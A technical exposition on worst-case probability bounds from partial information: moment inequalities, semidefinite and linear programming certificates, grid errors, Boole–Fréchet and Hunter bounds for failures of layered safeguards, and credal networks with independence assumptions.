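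The same steps prove Cantelli's inequality. If the threshold lies a distance t above the mean and the variance is σ², the probability of reaching it is at most σ²/(σ² + t²). The more familiar Chebyshev inequality gives a larger bound, σ²/t², here 4/81 ≈ 0.049, because it also covers deviations below the mean. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, trace Cantelli's inequality back at least to an exercise in a 1937 textbook and find it strange that recent textbooks ignore it.

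Knowing the variance of L doesn't help if it is 9 or more, because Cantelli's bound is then no lower than Markov's and the upper probability stays at 0.1. For a variance of exactly 20, no distribution attains 0.1, but some come arbitrarily close by giving a tiny probability to an enormous loss, which raises the variance while hardly affecting the mean. With infinitely many outcomes, an upper probability may therefore be a limit instead of a maximum, but it is still the lowest valid bound.

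### Higher moments

The expected values of L, L², L³ and so on are called moments. Given the first k of them, the dual asks for a polynomial of degree at most k that lies on or above the harm indicator, the function that is 1 for harmful values and 0 for the others. Suppose the owner also knows that E[L³] = 35. The polynomial x(x − 3)²/490 is at least 0 for x ≥ 0, equals 1 at x = 10 and rises from there. Its expected value is

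(35 − 6 × 5 + 9 × 1)/490 = 1/35 ≈ 0.029.

Losses of 0, 3 and 10 with probabilities 11/15, 5/21 and 1/35 have the required moments and attain the bound. Unlike the proof of Cantelli's inequality, this proof requires L to be nonnegative, because the polynomial is negative for x < 0.

For higher degrees, a computer can search for the polynomial by using sums of squares. A sum of squared polynomials is never negative, and in one variable every polynomial that is never negative can be written in this way. A polynomial is at least 1 for all x ≥ 10 exactly when subtracting 1 leaves a sum of squares plus (x − 10) times another sum of squares. For Cantelli's polynomial,

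q(x) − 1 = (9(x − 10)/85)² + (18/85)(x − 10).

A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as vᵀQv, where v is the vector of powers 1, x, x² and so on, and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. We can therefore search over all sums of squares by varying Q. The polynomial's coefficients are linear in the entries of Q, so the problem is a linear program with the extra condition on Q's eigenvalues. This is called a semidefinite program, and efficient solvers exist for it. Bertsimas and Popescu show that one semidefinite program gives the sharp bound for any number of moments of a single quantity, and they give formulas for up to three moments.

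A semidefinite solver also rounds its numbers, so its polynomial may dip slightly below the indicator. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, convert the solver's output to fractions and check it with a separate program in exact arithmetic. If the polynomial fails, they look for one that proves a bound a billionth or a millionth higher. AI agents proposed many of the polynomials and worst cases, but only the checker could certify a result.

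Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. For a quantity with a kurtosis of at most κ, and a threshold far enough out at t standard deviations above the mean, Li and colleagues prove the sharp bound

(κ − 1)/((t² − 1)² + κ − 1).

For large t, Cantelli's bound on the probability of being at least t standard deviations above the mean falls as 1/t², while a bound that also uses the kurtosis falls as 1/t⁴. To guarantee that the probability of reaching a threshold is at most 1% from the mean and variance alone, the threshold must be 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. If the kurtosis is also known to be at most 3, a threshold 3.88 standard deviations above the mean is enough.

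The owner's threshold is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. A kurtosis of at most 5 gives a bound of about 0.0107, which is valid for L but not sharp, because the worst case includes negative losses. A kurtosis cap above about 19.3 would not improve on Cantelli's inequality, because the worst case for that inequality satisfies the cap.

A kurtosis cap of 3 would give about 0.0054, but the owner could not use this figure. A nonnegative loss with mean 1 and variance 4 has a kurtosis of at least 3.25, which it reaches if the loss is 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The credal set is therefore empty, yet the formula still returns a number, so moment assessments need a consistency check like any others.

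With several uncertain quantities, some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Bertsimas and Popescu prove that computing the sharp bound is then NP-hard in general if it uses third or higher moments, or second moments when the quantities can't be negative. Jean Lasserre's hierarchy approximates the sharp bound with a sequence of ever larger semidefinite programs. Each program gives a valid upper bound, and under mild conditions these bounds converge to the sharp one.

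Loureiro and Cunis (2026), in *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, apply the hierarchy to systems that move according to known equations from an uncertain starting state, including an object in orbit. Given some moments of the starting state, or intervals for them, they bound the probability that the system enters an unsafe region within a fixed time. The usual assumption that the starting state is normally distributed may understate the risk, and their method does not need it.

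### Why a grid understates the bound

A simpler approach is to replace the infinite range of L with a grid of points and solve an ordinary linear program, but the answer can be too low because the grid omits some outcomes. With mean 1 and variance 4, a grid of whole numbers gives 4/90 ≈ 0.0444, below the true value of 4/85 ≈ 0.0471. The dual solution, x(x − 1)/90, is at least 0 at every whole number but falls to −1/360 at x = 1/2, so 4/90 is not a valid upper bound when L can take values between 0 and 1.

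The error can be larger if the grid does not include the threshold. On a grid of multiples of 4, the smallest harmful loss is 12, so using the mean alone gives an upper probability of 1/12 instead of 1/10.

The remedy is the same as for rounding errors, which is to add the dual solution's largest shortfall to the bound. The search for it must cover the whole range of L, including the values between and beyond the grid points. For the whole-number grid, this gives

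4/90 + 1/360 = 17/360 ≈ 0.0472,

which is valid and only slightly too high. Zhang (2026), in *How much rate heterogeneity can finite kinetic data hide?*, also checks the dual curve between grid points, for a problem in which the polynomials are replaced by combinations of exponentials. Zhang notes that a grid can fail completely when the data are exact, because they may require a point that is on no grid.

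If the exact minimum is hard to find, a limit on the slope can replace it. For a related problem, *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026) derives a similar allowance proportional to the largest distance from any point to the grid. Such allowances can be crude when the grid is coarse. The slope of x(x − 1)/90 reaches about 0.21 just below the threshold, and no point is more than 0.5 from a whole number, so the allowance is about 0.11, more than twice the bound. Grid steps of 0.001 would reduce it to about 0.0001.

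An exchange method adds points only where they are needed:

1. Solve the program on a coarse grid.
2. Find the point where the dual solution falls furthest short.
3. Add that point and solve again, until the shortfall is small enough.

The method starts from whole numbers. Adding 0.5 raises the result from 0.0444 to 0.0468, and then adding 0.75 raises it to 0.0469. The remaining shortfall is about 0.0002, so the upper probability is between 0.0469 and 0.0472. López and Still consider exchange methods generally more efficient than refining the whole grid.

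In imprecise probability, the infinite case is less developed than the finite one. Troffaes has published Python code, *lowprev-lsip*, for solving semi-infinite programs for lower expected values, but it has no packaged release. In 2011, Troffaes and Hable listed extending their robustness results to infinite sets of outcomes as an open problem.

### Optimal Uncertainty Quantification

Harm often depends on several uncertain inputs, and a physical model describes how. Owhadi and colleagues developed a general method for such problems and tested it on one in which a laboratory gun fires a steel ball 1.8 mm across at a steel plate. The plate is between 1.524 and 2.667 mm thick, the ball's speed is between 2.1 and 2.8 km/s, and its angle of impact is between 0 and 30 degrees from head-on. They count a shot as a failure if the ball doesn't pierce the plate. A formula fitted to 56 experiments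 predicts the area of the hole.

They assumed that the three inputs are independent and that the average hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². The table gives their upper bounds on the probability of failure.

| Further information | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| How much each input can change the hole area, using McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| The same information, using the sharp bound | 43.7% |
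| The formula for the hole area | 37.9% |
| The formula, and a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| The formula, and a median angle of 15 degrees | 36.5% |
| The formula, and an angle of exactly 30 degrees | 28.0% |
| The formula, and a uniform distribution over all the inputs | 3.8% |

McDiarmid's inequality is a standard bound for functions of independent inputs. The drop from 66.4% to 43.7% requires no new information, since both figures use the same assumptions. All the later reductions require more information about the gun, the plates or the formula. According to the paper, the gap between 28.0% and 3.8% reflects missing information, not a weakness of the method.

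In the worst case behind the 37.9%, the plate has its minimum thickness with probability 0.621 and its maximum with probability 0.379, and every ball hits head-on at 2.289 km/s, just too slow to pierce the thick plate. At that speed the hole in a thin plate is about 8.86 mm², so the average hole area is 0.621 × 8.86 ≈ 5.5 mm², the lowest allowed. This is Markov's argument with the threshold at the bottom of the range. The next measurements should probably aim to narrow the range of thicknesses, which should lower the bound. A lower maximum angle would not lower it, because the worst case uses an angle of 0.

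Owhadi and colleagues also use the bounds to choose experiments. For each proposed measurement, they compute which results are possible if the system is safe and which are possible if it is not. If a failure probability of up to 30% is acceptable, at most 59.9% of an unsafe system's shots can have speeds in the upper half of the range, so a measured share of 70% would prove the system safe. If only 10% is acceptable, the share must exceed 90% to prove safety.

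Independence makes the problem nonlinear, so they replaced linear programming with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by trial and error. A theorem shows that two points per input are enough, but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best ones. The figures from 37.9% to 28.0% therefore lack the certificate that a dual solution would provide, and they would be too low if the search stopped too early.

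A successor paper, *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (Jin and Sun, 2025), uses moments that engineers know separately for different parts of an input's range. The plant owner might know, for example, that one monthly loss in ten is 5 or more, and that those losses average 6. At most a fifth of them can then reach 10, so the upper probability of harm is 0.02. Jin and Sun's bounds tightened as they added moments or divided the ranges more finely. For extremely rare failures, they think the method is mainly useful in practice for lowering the upper bound, which can serve as a conservative criterion for safe design. For a ballistic problem with ten inputs, they estimated failure probabilities by sampling, which was up to a hundred times faster and had an error below 1%. A bound computed this way is an estimate, so it needs a margin for that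 error.

### Shape assumptions

The worst-case distributions so far put all the probability on two or three values, which is implausible for many physical quantities. A modeller can exclude them by assuming the distribution is unimodal, meaning its density rises to a single peak and then falls.

In the simplest case, the distribution has its peak at 0, so larger losses are never more likely than smaller ones. Every such distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions that start at 0, possibly with some probability at 0. The linear program has the same form, but its unknowns are the weights of these uniform distributions instead of the probabilities of single points. A uniform distribution from 0 to y has mean y/2 and exceeds 10 with probability 1 − 10/y if y is above 10. With a mean loss of 1, the worst case is a mixture of a uniform distribution from 0 to 20 with weight 0.1 and a loss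 of 0 with weight 0.9. The upper probability of a loss above 10 is therefore 0.05, half of Markov's bound.

*Constructive approaches to concentration inequalities with independent random variables* (2024) describes how Popescu extended this idea in 2005 to other families of distributions, including symmetric ones, and reduced the one-variable problems to semidefinite programs.

If the position of the peak is unknown, the Vysochanskii–Petunin inequality applies. As *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type* (2022) states it, any unimodal quantity W satisfies

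P(|W| ≥ w) ≤ (4/9) E[W²]/w²

when w² is at least 8/3 of E[W²]. Setting W = L − 5/9 and w = 10 − 5/9 turns the ratio E[W²]/w² into 4/85. The bound on harm becomes (4/9) × (4/85) ≈ 0.021, less than half of Cantelli's.

This reduction requires good evidence for the assumed shape. Ordinary losses may cluster near 0 while a rare kind of accident produces losses of around 10, which gives the distribution a second peak. Assuming a single peak rules out that accident without anyone having considered it. A histogram of routine months can't support the assumption, because it contains few or no accidents.

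### Moments estimated from data

Moments usually come from samples, which can miss rare, large losses. Suppose the true distribution is the worst case for Cantelli's inequality, with a loss of 10 in about one month out of 21. Twenty months of records then have a 38% chance of containing no such loss. If they contain none, every recorded loss is 5/9 and the sample variance is 0, so entering the sample moments as exact values gives an upper probability of 0 for a loss of 10. Higher moments are even more sensitive to missing large losses because they depend more on them.

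Intervals are safer than exact values if they are wide enough to allow for losses missing from the sample. Choosing intervals with a stated level of confidence is a statistical problem, but including them in the linear program is easy. A positive multiplier applies to the upper end of an interval and a negative one to the lower end. If the mean of L is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the mean square is between 4.5 and 5.5, the upper probability of harm rises from 0.047 to about 0.054.

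The worst case then has the lowest possible mean, 0.9, and the highest mean square, because for a fixed mean square, a lower mean allows a larger variance. Replacing the interval for the mean with the single value 1.1, which seems cautious because it assumes a higher average loss, would give a bound of only 0.051.

Zhang applies interval bounds to light from a mixture of two fluorescent dyes, whose glow fades with average lifetimes of 0.48 and 4.03 nanoseconds. A single lifetime of 3.85 nanoseconds fits all nine measured ratios, so an analyst who relied on the best fit could conclude that there was only one dye. The bounds show that the measurements imply less. At least 54.49% of the light in the first time window used must come from lifetimes between 1 and 8 nanoseconds, but none of it has to come from lifetimes between 2 and 6 nanoseconds.

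## Combining the failure probabilities of several safeguards

In the plant's worst case, every monitor outage coincides with a faulty command. The same problem arises with several safeguards, because test records may show how often each one fails but not how often they fail together. Suppose that a monitor, an interlock and a human operator can each stop a dangerous command, and that each fails to stop one in ten. Harm then requires all three to fail. If each safeguard instead protected a separate tank, a single failure would be enough to cause harm.

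Three safeguards that either work or fail give eight outcomes. Because the failure rates are equal, only the number of failures matters here. Write yₖ for the probability that exactly k safeguards fail. The program's rows then reduce to

y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃ = 0.3

y₀ + y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1

The first row fixes the expected number of failures. So the probability of total failure, y₃, is at most 0.1, and it reaches this bound when the three safeguards always fail together. The probability of at least one failure, y₁ + y₂ + y₃, is at most 0.3, and it reaches this bound when no two ever fail together.

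For n safeguards with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives the Boole–Fréchet bounds:

max(0, Σpᵢ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min pᵢ

max pᵢ ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, Σpᵢ)

Each upper bound has a simple dual certificate. A multiplier of 1 on the most reliable safeguard proves the first, because total failure can't be more common than failure of that safeguard. A multiplier of 1 on every safeguard proves the second. Kaski and colleagues recount that Boole found the limits on the probability of at least one failure and that Maurice Fréchet showed they are the best possible. The first upper bound is discouraging for anyone who relies on layers of protection, because a hundred safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 have the same upper probability of total failure as one such safeguard.

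### What pairwise tests add

Suppose that further tests show that any two of the three safeguards fail together with probability 0.01. This is 0.1 × 0.1, so each pair is independent. The new information adds the row

y₂ + 3y₃ = 0.03,

because a total failure contains three pairs. Only one number now remains unknown, the probability t that all three fail. It lies between 0 and 0.01, since three safeguards can't fail together more often than two of them do. At least one fails with probability 0.27 + t, and at least two fail with probability 0.03 − 2t.

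| Upper probability | At least one fails | At least two fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates only | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Failure rates and pairs | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Exact value under full independence | 0.271 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

With the pairwise tests, a single distribution attains both 0.28 and 0.01:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.01 |
| Only the monitor fails | 0.09 |
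| Only the interlock fails | 0.09 |
| Only the operator fails | 0.09 |
| None fails | 0.72 |

Each safeguard fails with probability 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1, and each pair fails together with probability 0.01. The safeguards would therefore pass every pairwise test of independence, yet total failure is ten times as likely as under full independence. The middle column of the first table has a different worst case, in which t = 0 and the three safeguards never all fail together.

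Adding more safeguards may not lower the upper probability that they all fail if their failures are only known to be pairwise independent. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) includes a case with eleven pairwise independent events, each with probability 0.1, that can all occur together with probability 0.01. If each event is the failure of a safeguard, then in this worst case exactly one safeguard fails 99% of the time and all eleven fail the other 1%. Under full independence, the probability that all eleven fail would be one in a hundred billion.

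This worst case is somewhat contrived, because a common cause disables every safeguard at once and otherwise no two fail together. If a common cause had probability 0.01 and the safeguards otherwise failed independently, each pair would fail together with probability about 0.018, and pairwise tests could reveal it. Pairwise data alone can't exclude the contrived case, but testing all three safeguards together can. If all three face the same 300 randomly chosen dangerous commands and never all fail on the same command, the test rules out a total failure probability of 0.01 at 95% confidence. Showing in the same way that the probability is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 commands.

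### Hunter, Kounias and Prékopa

When one failure is enough for harm, adding the failure probabilities counts every overlap more than once. Subtracting all the pairwise probabilities would go too far, because an outcome with three failures would then count 3 − 3 = 0 times. A safe choice is to subtract only pairs that form a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the events without a loop. If k events occur, at most k − 1 of these links join two of them, so the outcome still counts at least once. Therefore

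P(at least one fails) ≤ Σpᵢ − Σpᵢⱼ over the links in the tree,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that events i and j both occur. Hunter (1976), in *An upper bound for the probability of a union*, finds the best tree with Kruskal's algorithm, which takes the pairs in order of decreasing probability and skips any that would close a loop. An earlier bound by Kounias considers only stars, trees in which one event links to all the others.

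An example from Ramachandra and Natarajan shows the difference. Four events have probabilities 0.35, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.20, which add up to 0.87. The probabilities of the pairs are:

| Pair | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

The best star has event 4 at its centre and gives a bound of 0.87 − 0.067 = 0.803. Hunter's algorithm takes pairs 1–4 and 1–3, skips 3–4 because it would close a loop, and takes 2–4, for a bound of 0.87 − 0.070 = 0.800. The full linear program gives 0.784. One certificate for this bound subtracts the pairs 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4, which form a loop, and adds back the pair 1–2 so that no outcome counts less than once. Adding that pair back raises the bound by only 0.001, the pair's probability.

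András Prékopa's approach needs less information. It uses only the total of the single probabilities, S₁, and the total of the pairwise probabilities, S₂. The unknowns are again the probabilities yₖ that exactly k events occur, with the rows

Σ k yₖ = S₁ and Σ (k(k − 1)/2) yₖ = S₂.

The program has n + 1 unknowns instead of 2ⁿ, and it can also bound the probability that at least a given number of safeguards fail. For at least one failure, its upper bound is the smaller of 1 and S₁ − 2S₂/n. This gives 0.8165 in the example, which is looser than either tree bound. However, a theorem in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (Boros and Lee, 2021) implies that it is the sharpest bound possible from these two totals alone.

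A larger program by Prékopa and Gao has n² unknowns and uses a separate pairwise total for each event. Its upper bound on the probability of at least one failure is still S₁ − 2S₂/n, because it allows some combinations of unknowns that no distribution can produce. Boros and Lee add constraints that exclude these combinations. In their random tests, this reduced the average excess over the sharp bound from 5.6% to 3.5% for seven events, and from 16.6% to 13.7% for eighteen. In *Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability*, Yang, Alajaji and Takahara use every pairwise probability and prove that their program is sharp for up to five events.

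| Method | Bound in the example | Cost for n events | When it is sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boole | 0.870 | One sum | No information about overlaps, or no overlaps |
| Prékopa's two totals | 0.8165 | n + 1 unknowns | Equal single probabilities and equal pairwise ones |
| Kounias | 0.803 | n sums | Pairwise independence |
| Hunter | 0.800 | One spanning tree | Pairwise independence, or no overlaps outside the tree |
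| Yang and colleagues | 0.784 | Unknowns grow as n³ | Up to five events |
| Full program | 0.784 | 2ⁿ unknowns | Always |

Hunter's bound is also sharp when only lower limits on the pairwise overlaps are known. The bound therefore suits incident records that may have missed some joint failures, since a larger overlap than recorded only lowers the probability of at least one failure.

Kaski and colleagues prove that computing the sharp bound is NP-hard, even when the inputs are consistent and include only single and pairwise probabilities, so no fast method is likely to give it in every case. The modeller must also check that the inputs are consistent, as with any assessments.

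### When pairwise independence helps

If every pair is independent, the inputs are always consistent, since full independence satisfies them. The sharp bound also has a simple formula. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that when pₙ is the largest of the probabilities,

upper P(at least one fails) = min(1, Σpᵢ − pₙ(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)).

Under pairwise independence, the four probabilities from the example give 0.87 − 0.35 × 0.52 = 0.688. They also prove that Boole's bound is never more than 4/3 of the bound under pairwise independence. The ratio reaches 4/3 when the largest probability is 0.5 and the others add up to 0.5, where the two bounds are 1 and 0.75. Evidence of pairwise independence can therefore lower the bound on the probability of at least one failure by at most a quarter, and by much less when failures are rare. It can lower the bound on the probability that all the safeguards fail by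 far more, as in the fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

The same authors conjectured in 2025 that the 4/3 limit holds for a much wider class of harms, in which no further failure reduces the damage or adds more than it would have if fewer safeguards had already failed. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2026), in *Counterexample to a conjecture on the pairwise independent correlation gap using AI*, disproved this with the help of GPT-5.5 Pro, using an example with five events and a ratio of 640/479, or about 1.336. Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, proved with AI assistance that 4/3 is correct for four events and that the largest possible ratio approaches e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 as the number of events grows. For damage of this kind, pairwise independence can therefore lower the upper expected damage by as much as 37% in large systems, the same limit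 as for full independence.

### Safeguards that fail together

Independence is often a poor assumption even for pairs. Utkin's example is two programs that run in parallel as backups but were written in the same programming language. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured joint failures of AI agents on retail and financial tasks and judged each result with fixed code. In one arm of 6,000 tasks, an agent passed its work to a second agent that ran the same model. The first failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%, just below the Boole–Fréchet limit of 37.2%.

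Some of this overlap may arise because the second agent received the first one's mistakes. But the researchers also found that failures were strongly associated among agents that worked separately. Replacing the second agent with a model from another vendor reduced the joint failure rate only to 33.1%, compared with the 14.0% expected if the failures were independent.

Linear programming bounded the probability that at least one of four agents running the same model would fail, based on results from 717 tasks. If the measured frequencies are treated as exact, the figures for single agents and pairs put this probability between 44.4% and 49.2%. Adding the figures for each group of three narrows the range to between 46.6% and 47.3%, and the observed rate was 46.7%. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence raises the upper bound to 75.5% with pairs and 58.8% with groups of three. Most of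 the remaining gap between the upper bound and the observed rate comes from the limited number of tasks, so more testing would reduce it.

Fitting a standard model of dependence instead can give a tighter figure, but that figure may be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case with three components in which a common model fits all the single and pairwise probabilities exactly. Under the model, the probability of at least one failure is 0.608, but the true value is 0.670. The model's 95% upper limit covered the true value in 72 of 200 trials with 250 simulated tasks, and in only 2 of 200 with 2,000 tasks, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong number. The upper limit from linear programming covered the true value in every trial.

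### Quantities with more than two values

Safeguards may also limit a quantity without stopping it. Suppose two tanks each leak between 0 and 1 tonne, with all amounts equally likely, and a total of at least 1.8 tonnes is harmful. Each leak's distribution, called its marginal, is known, but their joint distribution is not. The linear program now has rows that fix both marginals. This is an optimal transport problem, first posed about moving material at the lowest cost. With three or more quantities, it is called multimarginal.

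The total can reach 1.8 only if both leaks are at least 0.8, which has probability at most 0.2. This bound is attained if the second leak equals 1.8 minus the first whenever the first is at least 0.8, and equals the first otherwise. The probability would be only 0.02 if the leaks were independent and 0.1 if they were always equal, so perfect correlation is not the worst case here.

The worst cases for different thresholds may also be incompatible. The upper probability is 0.4 for at least 1.6 tonnes and 0.2 for at least 1.8 tonnes, which gives a sum of 0.6. But *Sums of two dependent uniform random variables* (2026) proves that the two probabilities can add up to at most 0.4. If an owner pays one fine for each threshold reached, the expected number of fines is at most 0.4, and adding the separate bounds overstates this maximum by half.

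Some larger transport problems have efficient solutions. In *Robust risk management via multi-marginal optimal transport*, Ennaji, Mérigot and colleagues (2022) give explicit formulas for a class of risk measures when each uncertain quantity is a single number. *Polynomial-time algorithms for Multimarginal Optimal Transport problems with structure* (2020) gives an efficient algorithm for computing the lowest probability that a whole network stays connected when its links fail with known probabilities but unknown dependence.

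### Reliability by natural extension

Engineers have applied natural extension to reliability since at least the 1990s. Utkin and Kozine (2001), in *Computing the Reliability of Complex Systems*, consider two components in series, so the system works only if both do. The first works for the required time with probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and the second with probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Without any assumption about dependence, the system works with probability at least 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1 and at most 0.4, so it fails with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Assuming independence would narrow this to between 0.64 and 0.76.

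They also bound the average lifetime of three components in parallel, where the system lasts as long as its longest-lived component. The components' average lifetimes lie between 10 and 12, 8 and 14, and 12 and 13. The system's average lifetime is at least 12, because the system lasts at least as long as each component, and at most 12 + 14 + 13 = 39. It approaches 39 only if each component usually fails almost at once but occasionally lasts extremely long, and no two components last long at the same time.

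When the components come with different kinds of information, Utkin and Kozine solve small programs for each component, combine the results into bounds for the system, and use those bounds in a final program. This avoids one very large program, but the resulting bounds may be looser. They apply the method to two independent components in series and bound the probability that the system lasts at least 13 hours. An average system lifetime of at most 11.3 hours gives an upper bound of 11.3/13 ≈ 0.87, by Markov's inequality. A mean square of at most 130 lowers the bound to 130/169 ≈ 0.77. The two components last at least 12 hours with probabilities of at most 0.4 and 0.9, which lowers the bound to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Without independence, it would be 0.4.

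These are upper bounds on success. If harm means failing before 13 hours, we need the lower probability of lasting that long, which remains 0 throughout. The second component lasts at least 12 hours with probability 0.8 or more, but the assessments are consistent with it always failing before 13 hours. A useful bound on early failure would need evidence about how often it survives the hour between 12 and 13.

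## Adding independence and causal structure

The plant's upper probability of 0.011 comes from a worst case in which every monitor outage coincides with a faulty command. Suppose the engineers have good reason to believe that the two failures are independent, perhaps because the controller and the monitor share no hardware, software or power supply. Then P(F and M) = P(F)P(M). The earlier argument showed that P(H) is at most 0.1P(F) + 0.9P(F and M), so

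P(H) ≤ P(F)(0.1 + 0.9P(M)) ≤ 0.02 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00218.

A distribution reaches this figure if both failure rates are at their limits, harm follows every faulty command during an outage, and harm follows a tenth of the other faulty commands. Independence therefore cuts the upper probability to about a fifth of its value without that assumption. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If a shared cause produced a fault and an outage together for only one command in a thousand, it would add almost 0.0009 to the upper probability.

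### Why the program is no longer linear

In terms of the program's unknowns, independence is the equation

x₁ + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)(x₁ + x₂ + x₅),

which multiplies unknowns by one another. If the engineers knew one of the rates exactly, say P(M) = 0.01, the equation would become x₁ + x₂ = 0.01(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), an ordinary row. The difficulty arises only when both rates are uncertain.

Linear constraints always define a convex set, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members, but the distributions under which two events are independent don't form such a set. Suppose that half of all commands go to a plant where nothing ever fails, and half go to one where faults (F) and outages (M) occur independently with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01. Across all commands, P(F) = 0.01 and P(M) = 0.005, but the probability of both is 0.0001, twice the product P(F)P(M). This is because a fault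 is evidence that the command went to the worse plant, where outages are more common. Engineers who have established independence at each site therefore can't assume it for the pooled records.

Mixtures don't raise the upper probability of harm, because a mixture's probability of harm is an average of its members' probabilities. Much of the literature therefore uses strong independence. *Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) defines the credal set under strong independence as the distributions under which the variables are independent, together with all mixtures of them. Including the mixtures restores convexity, but the enlarged set can need too many rows to list.

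### Handling the product

The simplest option is to leave out independence and keep the valid but looser bound of 0.011, which may be low enough for the decision.

Another option is to replace the product with linear limits on it. Since P(M) is at most 0.01, the product P(F)P(M) is at most 0.01P(F), which gives the row

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.01(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

Adding this row to the original program lowers the upper probability to 0.00218, so the relaxation is exact here. The program also gives multipliers that certify this bound: 0.109 for faulty commands, 0.9 for the new row and 1 for harm with the monitor up. With several overlapping products, such rows usually leave the bound somewhat above the exact value.

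The same row follows from epistemic irrelevance, which is weaker than independence. One variable is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning its value leaves the bounds on the other unchanged. Here, learning that a command is faulty would leave the upper bound of 0.01 on the probability of an outage unchanged, so P(M | F) ≤ 0.01. Engineers with suitable records could also assess this conditional bound directly. If the condition holds in both directions, the variables are epistemically independent. De Bock (2018), in *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces*, points out that this definition applies more widely than the usual one because it refers to a model of uncertainty, which need not consist of probabilities.

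Epistemic irrelevance can give a looser bound than strong independence. Suppose that two sensors each give a high reading with probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and that harm occurs if they disagree. An example in Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, implies that the upper probability of disagreement is 1/2 under strong independence but 6/11 under epistemic irrelevance. Cozman and de Campos (2014), in *Kuznetsov independence for interval-valued expectations and sets of probability distributions*, list a distribution that attains 6/11:

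| First sensor | Second sensor | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 2/11 |
| High | Low | 3/11 |
| Low | High | 3/11 |
| Low | Low | 3/11 |

The second sensor reads high with probability 2/5 after a high reading from the first, and with probability 1/2 after a low one. Both values lie in the permitted range, so neither reading changes the bounds, even though the readings are correlated. One more linear constraint rules out this distribution. If a and b are the two sensors' probabilities of reading high, neither exceeds 0.5, so (0.5 − a)(0.5 − b) cannot be negative. Under independence, both sensors read high with probability ab, which must therefore be at least 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25. With this constraint, the upper probability of disagreement is 1/2 again.

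The remaining option is to keep the products and solve a multilinear program, where unknowns can be multiplied together but not squared. Solvers usually divide the range of an unknown such as P(M) into pieces and apply linear limits to each piece. The highest of the resulting bounds is valid for the whole range, and dividing the pieces further tightens it. Mauá and Cozman describe such solvers as slow and prone to numerical trouble. The slides *Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020) give a limit of a few dozen variables.

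A faster method fixes all the local probabilities except those of one variable, solves a linear program for these, and then moves to the next variable. The slides list it as a "linear programming relaxation", but it approaches the upper probability from below, so its answer may be too low. Suppose two independent switches are each closed with probability between 0 and 0.6, and harm occurs if they are in the same position. If the search starts with both probabilities at 0.6, the probability of harm is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and lowering either probability alone reduces it. The search stops at 0.52, although harm is certain if both switches are always open.

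### Credal networks

Larger models usually contain many independence assumptions, which are easiest to state with a diagram. In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and arrows lead to it from its parents, the variables that influence it directly. Given its parents' values, a variable is independent of every other variable that isn't downstream of it. The probability of a complete outcome is therefore the product of each variable's conditional probability given its parents. A credal network has the same structure but replaces each exact distribution with a set of possible ones.

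Mauá and Cozman take an example from a United States intelligence estimate, whose writers called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". When asked what this meant, the writers gave odds ranging from 20/80 to 80/20. In the network, an assassination of Tito or a coup could cause a change of regime, which could influence a Soviet decision to invade. The diagram has no arrow between the assassination and the coup, so the two are independent in the model. If that is implausible, the diagram needs an arrow between them.

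The plant's network has arrows from F and M to H. Its local probabilities are P(F), between 0 and 0.02; P(M), between 0 and 0.01; the probability of harm after a fault during an outage, between 0 and 1; and the probability of harm after a fault with the monitor up, between 0 and 0.1. P(H) is linear in each of these probabilities when the others are fixed, so its maximum occurs at one of the 16 combinations of endpoints. That maximum is 0.00218.

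These unknowns also make it possible to include the engineers' judgement that a faulty command is at least as dangerous with the monitor down as with it up. In the network, this judgement is an inequality between two unknowns, whereas in the original program it involved products of unknowns. Products still appear in the formula for P(H).

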